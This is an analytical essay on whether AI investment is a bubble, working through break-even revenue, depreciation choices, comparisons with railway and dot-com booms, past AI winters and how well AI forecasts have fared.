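Sceptics often compare a year of AI revenue with several years of investment. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*, using figures from 2025, calculated that AI revenue of $50 billion a year was less than 2% of the $2.9 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected companies to invest in data centres from 2025 to 2028. This comparison overstates the gap, because a data centre earns money for more than one year.

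Wang and Chen give a fairer condition. In a given year, AI investment pays for itself if

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure/L + running costs + r × K

where L is the number of years the equipment lasts, K is the capital invested and r is the return that investors require. The first term on the right spreads the purchase price over the equipment's life.

If everything bought with the $765 billion that Goldman expects companies to spend in 2026 lasts five years, the yearly cost is $765 billion/5 = $153 billion. If half of each dollar of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, companies need $153 billion/0.5 = $306 billion of revenue a year to recover their money. The last column adds a 10% return on the $765 billion in the first year.

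| Equipment lasts | Yearly cost | Revenue needed to break even | Revenue needed with a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $255 billion | $510 billion | $663 billion |
| 5 years | $153 billion | $306 billion | $459 billion |
| 8 years | $96 billion | $191 billion | $344 billion |

The equipment's lifespan affects break-even revenue far more than small changes in interest rates do. An extra percentage point of required return adds only about $15 billion to the revenue needed in the first year, while cutting the equipment's life from five years to three adds $204 billion. If running costs took 70% of revenue instead of half, the break-even figure for a five-year life would rise from $306 billion to $510 billion.

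Real data centres contain assets with very different lifespans. If 60% of the money was spent on chips that lasted four years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that lasted twenty, the yearly cost would be about $130 billion and the break-even revenue about $260 billion.

These figures cover only one year's spending. If companies invested $765 billion every year in equipment that lasted five years, by the fifth year they would be writing off $765 billion a year and would need about $1.5 trillion in annual revenue to break even. That is about 30 times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November. Many other companies also sell AI, and some of the return is indirect, for example when AI improves the advertisements that Meta sells. Even so, the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast for several years.

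Companies also choose the server lifetime they use in their accounts. Chancellor points out that Google and Microsoft lengthened theirs from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta went from three to five and a half. A company with $60 billion of new servers would report a cost of $20 billion a year with a three-year lifetime and $10 billion with a six-year one. The longer lifetime would raise its reported profit by $10 billion a year without changing its cash. Six years may be reasonable, because old chips can do less demanding work for years. But if newer chips make them uneconomic after three, companies are overstating their profits now and will have to report the missing costs later.

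### Five layers, five different risks

Wang and Chen look at each layer of the AI industry separately because a single answer for the whole industry can hide large differences between companies.

| Layer | What supports current values | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | Few customers, duplicate orders, rival chips |
| Cloud | Existing customers and other profitable business | Spending to keep up with rivals that earns a low return |
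| Data centres and power | Sites and electricity are scarce | Loans that outlast the useful life of the chips inside |
| Models | Fast-growing revenue | High computing costs, cheap rivals, circular deals |
| Applications | Some products are built deeply into customers' work | Easy to copy, and customers can switch |

Duplicate orders are a familiar problem during shortages. A company that needs 100 chips may order 100 from each of two suppliers and plan to cancel whichever order is slower. Both suppliers see strong demand, but the company cancels one of the orders when supply catches up.

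Wang and Chen conclude that real revenue substantially supports the largest listed chip and cloud companies. They see more signs of a bubble in privately owned model companies, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. They call AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They made this judgement from other people's evidence as of May 2026 and produced no new estimates.

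Analysing the layers separately is sensible, but it can make chipmakers look safer than they are, because their revenue comes from spending by cloud and model companies. If those companies are overvalued and lose access to cheap funding, they will buy fewer chips, however profitable chipmakers were the year before. Wang and Chen recognise this danger and propose testing for it, but their evidence in favour of chip companies still depends on sales that an overheated market for models may have helped create.

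### Ranking AI among ten booms

The Economist compared AI with ten earlier bubbles to judge how much damage an AI crash might do. It scored each on factors including what started it, how much companies invested, how long the assets lasted and who bore the losses. Booms that begin with a political decision tend to do more harm than those that begin with an invention, because policy pushes many investors in the same direction. Losses do the most damage when they fall on banks, which then stop lending, and the least when they are spread thinly across many people.

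On this scoring, AI ranked behind only three huge nineteenth-century railway busts. The Economist calls the method "rough-and-ready", and the ranking, which depends on forecasts, reflects how harmful a crash would be rather than how likely it is. By the most generous estimate, American AI companies had invested 3–4% of GDP over four years, compared with 15–20% for British railways in the 1840s.

| | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2025–26 |
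|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Older lines paid dividends | Most internet companies lost money | Large at chip and cloud companies, but OpenAI makes a loss |
| Debt | Buyers paid for shares in instalments | Heavy in telecoms | Low at first, now growing fast |
| Yearly investment at its highest | 7% or 13% of GDP | About 1.3% of GDP for communications equipment | 1.6% of GDP for hyperscalers, forecast for 2026 |
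| Asset life | Decades | About 15 years | About 9 years |
| Who bears losses | Mostly private shareholders | Shareholders and telecoms lenders | Shareholders, insurers, pension funds and private lenders |

The two railway figures come from Odlyzko and The Economist, and the lower one would make the railway boom a less extreme comparison. The asset lives are The Economist's estimates for technology companies now and telecoms companies then. Asset lives matter most after a crash. If demand took six years to catch up with supply, an asset with a 15-year life would have nine years left, and one with a nine-year life would have three.

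Some of The Economist's reassurance soon became outdated. In 2025 it noted that the big technology companies had little debt and accounted for only 2% of the investment-grade bond market. A year later the IMF found that they were issuing a tenth of new investment-grade bonds. The first figure covers the whole market and the second only new bonds, but borrowing has clearly become more important.

American households also hold more of their wealth in shares than they did at the dot-com peak in 2000. Shares made up about 30% of their net worth in 2025, compared with 26% then. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, estimates that consumers cut their spending by 14 cents for each dollar of financial wealth they lose. On that estimate, a lasting loss of $1 trillion would reduce spending by about $140 billion, even if no bank were in trouble.

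### The case for a bubble

Baker thinks the bubble was already deflating in November 2026. By 23 November, shares were down for the year by 33% at Nvidia, 48% at Oracle and 45% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Oracle has no hugely profitable older business to pay for its data centres, and investors were demanding the kind of interest rate they charge risky borrowers. Baker also argues that questionable financing deals had propped up Nvidia and much of the AI economy.

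The weak financing deserves more attention than the 33% fall in prices, which is consistent with a bubble but doesn't establish one. Oracle's borrowing costs are more informative because lenders are paid a fixed amount and care mainly about whether the company can repay. But Oracle is unusually indebted, so its lenders' worries don't show that Microsoft or Alphabet is overvalued.

Chancellor made a broader case in January, before the sell-off. American shares then cost 40 times their average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, compared with an average of 17.6 since 1880 and a record of 43.5 in early 2000. Chancellor also thinks the hyperscalers are likely to overbuild because each fears losing customers if it holds back while a rival builds, even though all of them might be better off if they all spent less.

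A defender of current prices can reply that a ten-year average makes any company with fast-growing profits look expensive. Some of Chancellor's other evidence now looks weak. The essay put total AI revenue at less than $50 billion a year, a level OpenAI alone reached within months. It also relied on MIT's figure that 95% of projects fail, which does not measure what most readers think it does. The argument about overbuilding is harder to answer, because faster revenue growth gives each company a stronger reason to build.

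### The case that earnings support prices

BIS's *I. Progress and peril* attributes the rise in global shares before the sell-off to strong corporate earnings, led by technology companies. 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* ("Will AI Repeat the Internet Bubble?", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, also points to earnings. It argues that most dot-com companies depended on investors for cash, so a fall in their share prices could put them out of business. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can pay for AI with profits from software, advertising and cloud computing, and if AI disappoints, they can postpone data centres and stay in business. The commentary predicts that weak companies will fail and high prices will come down gradually, and calls a repeat of 2000 unlikely.

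This is a good argument that the hyperscalers will survive, but it is much less reassuring about their suppliers. If Microsoft postpones a data centre, it saves money, but Nvidia loses a sale, and so do the companies that would have provided the power equipment and the building. Cisco also survived the dot-com crash with a sound business, but its shares took 25 years to recover.

Accounting can also make a boom look more profitable than it is. Chancellor quotes the strategist Gerard Minack, who notes that the seller of equipment reports its profit at once while the buyer spreads the cost over years. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips that cost $40 billion to make, and the buyer writes them off over five years. In the first year the chipmaker's profit rises by $60 billion and the buyer's falls by $20 billion. Together they report $40 billion of extra profit even if nobody has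 paid to use the chips. If no more orders follow and the chips earn nothing, combined profits are $20 billion lower in each of the next four years, leaving a total loss of $40 billion over the five years.

High profits during the building phase are therefore not enough to show that prices are justified. Profits from people paying to use AI would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI, the main company specializing in selling AI, was still losing more than it took in. The dispute will narrow as companies report how much of their new capacity customers are paying for and how long the chips keep earning money. In their adjusted test, Chen and colleagues found no significant sign of a bubble in data up to December 2025, but they treated the investment itself as a reason for higher prices.

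### What falling shares reveal about use

Use of AI kept growing while AI shares fell. In mid-October, CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) described chip shares falling while chipmakers reported record profits. South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November, largely because of demand for chips. But chip orders measure investment, which can stay high for some time after investors lose confidence. British railway spending, for example, peaked in 1847, two years after railway shares did.

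A share price reflects the profits that investors expect and the return they require, and how much people use a product affects it only through profit. Suppose that in five years people use AI three times as much, but competition has cut the price of each use by 80%. Revenue would be 40% lower, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Shareholders would do badly even though users benefited greatly. A fall in AI share prices could mean that investors expect this outcome or that they expect customers to lose interest, and the fall alone doesn't show which.

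OpenAI's flat revenue is closer to a measure of use, but it too has several possible explanations. Customers may have used the models less, paid less for the same use, or moved to a competitor. The filing for Anthropic's public offering showed revenue rising rapidly in the same autumn, so OpenAI's results don't establish that the AI industry as a whole slowed down.

Falling share prices can still reduce use by making money harder to raise. A model company that can't sell shares or borrow may have to end its free service, raise prices or delay a new model. OpenAI and the smaller data-centre companies are more exposed to this than Alphabet, which can pay for Gemini from advertising revenue. Existing data centres would keep running under new owners as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and staff, even if the original investors never got their money back.

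## Forecast records: how well past patterns have predicted AI

People who predicted the end of an AI boom have been right at least once. In the late 1980s, AI companies failed and governments cut research funding, so anyone who expected the same after ChatGPT had a precedent. Many predictions about AI include dates or numbers, so we can check how accurate they were.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

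In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. Many programs of the time searched through possible sequences of actions, which works only when there are few sequences. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten steps.

Sponsors began to lose patience. After a critical report in 1966, American funding for machine translation mostly ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds for ending its support of an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. The same year, Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for much of the world's AI research, from funding work without a direct military use. Congress was worried about the military's influence on universities,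 so it might have imposed this restriction even if the AI programs had worked.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the years from 1974 to 1980 were not the AI winter that popular histories describe. Membership in the main American group for people interested in AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. These figures don't look like a collapse, but they can't rule out a fall in funding, because membership measures interest better than money. Haigh suspects that funding cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose researchers went on to write the memoirs.

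### Expert systems and the late 1980s

The next AI winter did happen, and it followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" would interview a doctor, for example, turn the answers into rules and run them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer found the faulty rule and went back to the doctor.

The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders into exact lists of parts. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied. Governments also spent heavily, partly because Japan had announced a large computing programme. In 1983 the Pentagon promised Congress self-driving military vehicles.

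At a 1984 conference of AI researchers, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up on its computing program, start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term "AI". He called this unlikely, but the Communications of the ACM article *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, describes much the same thing happening by the end of the decade.

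Budget cuts played a part, but expert systems were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own. Few other companies could afford that, especially since the boom had pushed up the pay of AI specialists, who were even scarcer than the experts the software was supposed to replace.

McDermott worried about specific promises that researchers might not be able to keep. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market in a similar way to AI at about the same time, and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. A sceptic who distrusted every bold idea from a university start-up would have been wrong about them.

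Some of the work survived the winter. Carnegie Mellon's Pentagon-funded research on self-driving vehicles helped later developers. Researchers on neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, carried on under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". A forecaster who predicted in 1984 that funding would collapse was right, but would have been wrong to conclude that AI had no future.

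### Glyph's cycle

A historian concluded in Technology's Stories (2018) that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts". That claim was based on two booms, and if Haigh is right, only one ended in a general bust.

In 2024 the programmer who writes as Glyph proposed a more detailed pattern. Willison (2024), in *A Grand Unified Theory of the AI Hype Cycle*, summarises it roughly like this:

1. Researchers discover a new mechanism and give it a name.
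2. People outside the field promote it as the route to true AI.
3. It becomes apparent that it isn't.
4. Practitioners quietly build it into useful products and play down the AI label.
5. Researchers discover another mechanism, and the cycle repeats.

Language models have clearly reached the second step, but the fourth doesn't describe them well. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph conceded that code-writing models "are everywhere now", and companies still sell them as AI. In mid-2025 Glyph had predicted a crash and a "winter". Around the start of 2026, Glyph listed the metaverse, Bitcoin and NFTs among the failed candidates for the next big thing and added, "It's also not AI". Glyph argued that if the technology could support an interesting product, it would already be doing so, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then.

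Glyph had a more specific argument too, a formula for whether a model saves time:

cost ratio = (W + I + C + E)/(P × H)

W is the time a person takes to write the request, I is the time the model takes to answer, C is the time spent checking the answer, and E is the price of the answer converted into working time. P is the chance that an answer is good enough, and H is the time the person would need without the model. A ratio above 1 means that using the model wastes time.

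In Glyph's example, a task takes a person 45 minutes, and each attempt with the model takes about 11. If the model usually needs two attempts, the ratio of time with the model to time without it is 22/45, or 0.49. With five attempts, it is 55/45, or 1.22. Glyph considered even two attempts optimistic. The method is sensible, but the result depends on the chance that each attempt succeeds, which rises as models improve. If the model succeeds the first time, the ratio falls to 0.24.

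By late 2026 Glyph's complaint had changed. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, Glyph accepted that AI outputs "are most often correct" but objected that the products give users no proper way to catch the errors. People can keep using a tool for decades despite that problem.

The third step may still come, and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 fits the predicted crash better than any change in the use of AI does. But the cycle has no dates, so nobody could have used it in 2024 to predict what 2026 would be like.

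### Others who called the peak

Around 2020, researchers told the BBC that AI might be about to enter another winter. In *AI winter is another turn of the hype cycle*, Bennett thought the report had a point. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020.

In March 2023 the writer Cory Doctorow compared AI to crypto in Pluralistic's *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, calling both solutions in search of a problem. He noted that Morgan Stanley had promoted cryptocurrency in 2021 and 2022 and was now calling AI a $6 trillion opportunity. That record casts doubt on the bank's judgment, but it is poor evidence about AI, because a bank that promotes everything will sometimes promote something that works.

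In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, The Scholarly Kitchen placed language models in Gartner's "trough of disillusionment". In April 2024, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #88* suggested that AI hype had peaked, partly because companies were spending ten times as much on chips as they earned. Both pieces identified real problems, but use and spending kept growing for years.

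Doctorow's *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023) drew a more useful distinction, between bubbles that leave something behind and those that don't. According to Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), Doctorow has since written a book that still treats AI as a bubble. Whether AI is a price bubble remains an open question, but the claim that AI had no problem to solve has held up much worse.

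Sceptics made similar mistakes about the internet. In Newsweek in 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll doubted that online shopping would replace shops, partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money online, which was a fair description at the time. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking system, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. In 1997 he conceded the error by putting his column in a blender and eating it. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine.

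People still quote these dismissals of the internet because it succeeded, but they rarely quote the equally confident dismissals of the metaverse. The famous mistakes therefore don't show that sceptics are usually wrong.

### Promises that AI's supporters missed

The people selling AI have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed:

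- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site chose the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of the success rate of AI forecasts in general. Altman's grade is also debatable, because many programmers were using agents by late 2025, though the agents had hardly joined the workforce as a colleague would.

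Hinton made the clearest mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits he was wrong. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a hospital can use better software to examine more patients instead of employing fewer doctors. Bolt, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one profession is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

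IBM made a more expensive mistake by relying on an impressive demonstration, which is weak evidence that customers will pay for a different product. Its Watson system beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on that success, as Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM.

### Scoring the forecasts

The fairest comparison collects numerical forecasts from many people and scores all of them, including the dull ones. Picking out only famous mistakes can make either side look foolish.

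In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, but they too expected slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

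| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
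| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics, where the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

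Todd attributes some of these errors to uncertainty about whether the faster pace of progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable. Superforecasters also tend to start from what usually happens and adjust cautiously. This works well when the world changes slowly, but it probably made their forecasts less accurate here.

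Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual job, would arrive by 2030. Critics accused Todd of believing company hype, and the review is a reply to them. To Todd's credit, it includes several forecasts that Todd got wrong.

The timing of the review also favours its conclusion. If someone predicts $90 billion of revenue by the end of December and companies reach $100 billion in July, the forecast has already proved too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of December. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by then and admits that this may be too optimistic. So a review in October will find a larger share of underestimates than one in January. But timing can't explain the mathematics results, where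 the gap was enormous.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record therefore supports predictions of slow economic change, but people who expected the technology itself to stall did badly.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel supplied many of Todd's numbers, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its figures on task length show how quickly models can approach a forecast. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

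The panel also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

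These forecasters don't expect AGI soon. The institute defined it as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and if so expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. Both groups have expected slower progress on tests of ability than actually occurred, so these dates may also be too late. But beating professionals in every such occupation is a much harder standard than a mathematics test, and we can't tell from past errors on tests how to correct the AGI dates.

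### Which earlier cases to count

People who reason from past hype use the base rate from earlier cases as a first estimate for the new one. Insurers do the same when they price a policy for a driver they have never met.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of millions of similar drivers, but no such records exist for technologies like AI. The chance that AI becomes important looks tiny if we group it with tulips and NFTs, and close to certain if we group it with railways and electricity. The people who chose each group also already knew how its members had turned out.

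One way out is to start with a broad group and then adjust for what we know about the new case. The standard rule is

new odds = starting odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the technology lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a hyped technology lasting are 1 to 2, a 33% chance, and that technologies that last are ten times as likely as others to reach mass use within four years. Language models reached mass use that quickly, so their odds of lasting rise to 10 to 2, an 83% chance.

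Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 300 hyped technologies, 100 last and 200 don't. If half of the lasting ones (50) and 5% of the others (10) reach mass use within four years, then 50 of the 60 technologies that spread this quickly are lasting ones.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Starting odds of lasting | Mass use ten times likelier | Mass use three times likelier |
|---|---|---|
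| 1 to 9 | 53% | 25% |
| 1 to 2 | 83% | 60% |
| 1 to 1 | 91% | 75% |

The lower multiplier may be closer to the truth, because a free chatbot can spread quickly without being very valuable to anyone. High revenue comes partly from having many users, so counting both as separate evidence would exaggerate the odds.

Still, the calculation shows the mistake in arguing in 2026 that AI will fade because NFTs did, which is to use the starting odds and ignore everything that has happened since. The calculation also covers only whether people keep using the technology, not whether investors make money. Most people who bought railway shares in 1845 lost money, even though railways lasted.

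### Does the analogy apply?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think older technologies are a good guide to AI, as long as we choose the right ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. A better model can appear overnight, but companies still have to build products around it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. The lack of any large effect on GDP so far fits their view.

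The best objection is that AI may be able to help with its own adoption, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. An agent that can write software, train staff and rewrite procedures could shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They can reply that a hospital would still need people to approve the changes and take responsibility for mistakes. This disagreement will probably be easier to settle in software companies than in hospitals.

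In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing term, and that talk of thinking machines helps companies raise money, cut wages and excuse poor services. On this view, warnings that AI might destroy humanity also advertise the product by making it sound powerful.

Bender and Hanna are right that sellers gain from exaggeration, as blockchain companies did, but a seller's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer checked every step. The trials of customer-support agents and programmers also measured work done rather than relying on sellers' claims. Bender and Hanna's argument is stronger on wages and on who will keep the gains, which no benchmark measures.

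Others think all the historical comparisons fail because no earlier technology could do research on itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that we might soon build an AI system able to develop its own successor, which could then do the same. Understanding AI describes the AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, which is a better record than most sceptics have. But AI hasn't yet taken over the research, so events so far don't test the part of the scenario that has no precedent.

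In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the writer Freddie deBoer criticises the blogger Scott Alexander for insisting that AI is "not ordinary technology", and thinks people have stopped asking for proof of such claims. An unprecedented event can't have a base rate, but that is no reason to assume it will happen. Computers have also helped engineers design better computers for decades, so the idea of machines helping to improve machines isn't entirely new.

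A more serious difficulty is that research may depend on steps AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so research goes less than twice as fast. If AI speeds up 95% of the work, the project takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days, about seven times as fast. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about such an acceleration because specialists disagreed about what it would mean. We can't use the history of tulips, railways and NFTs to estimate what share of AI research AI will be able to do.
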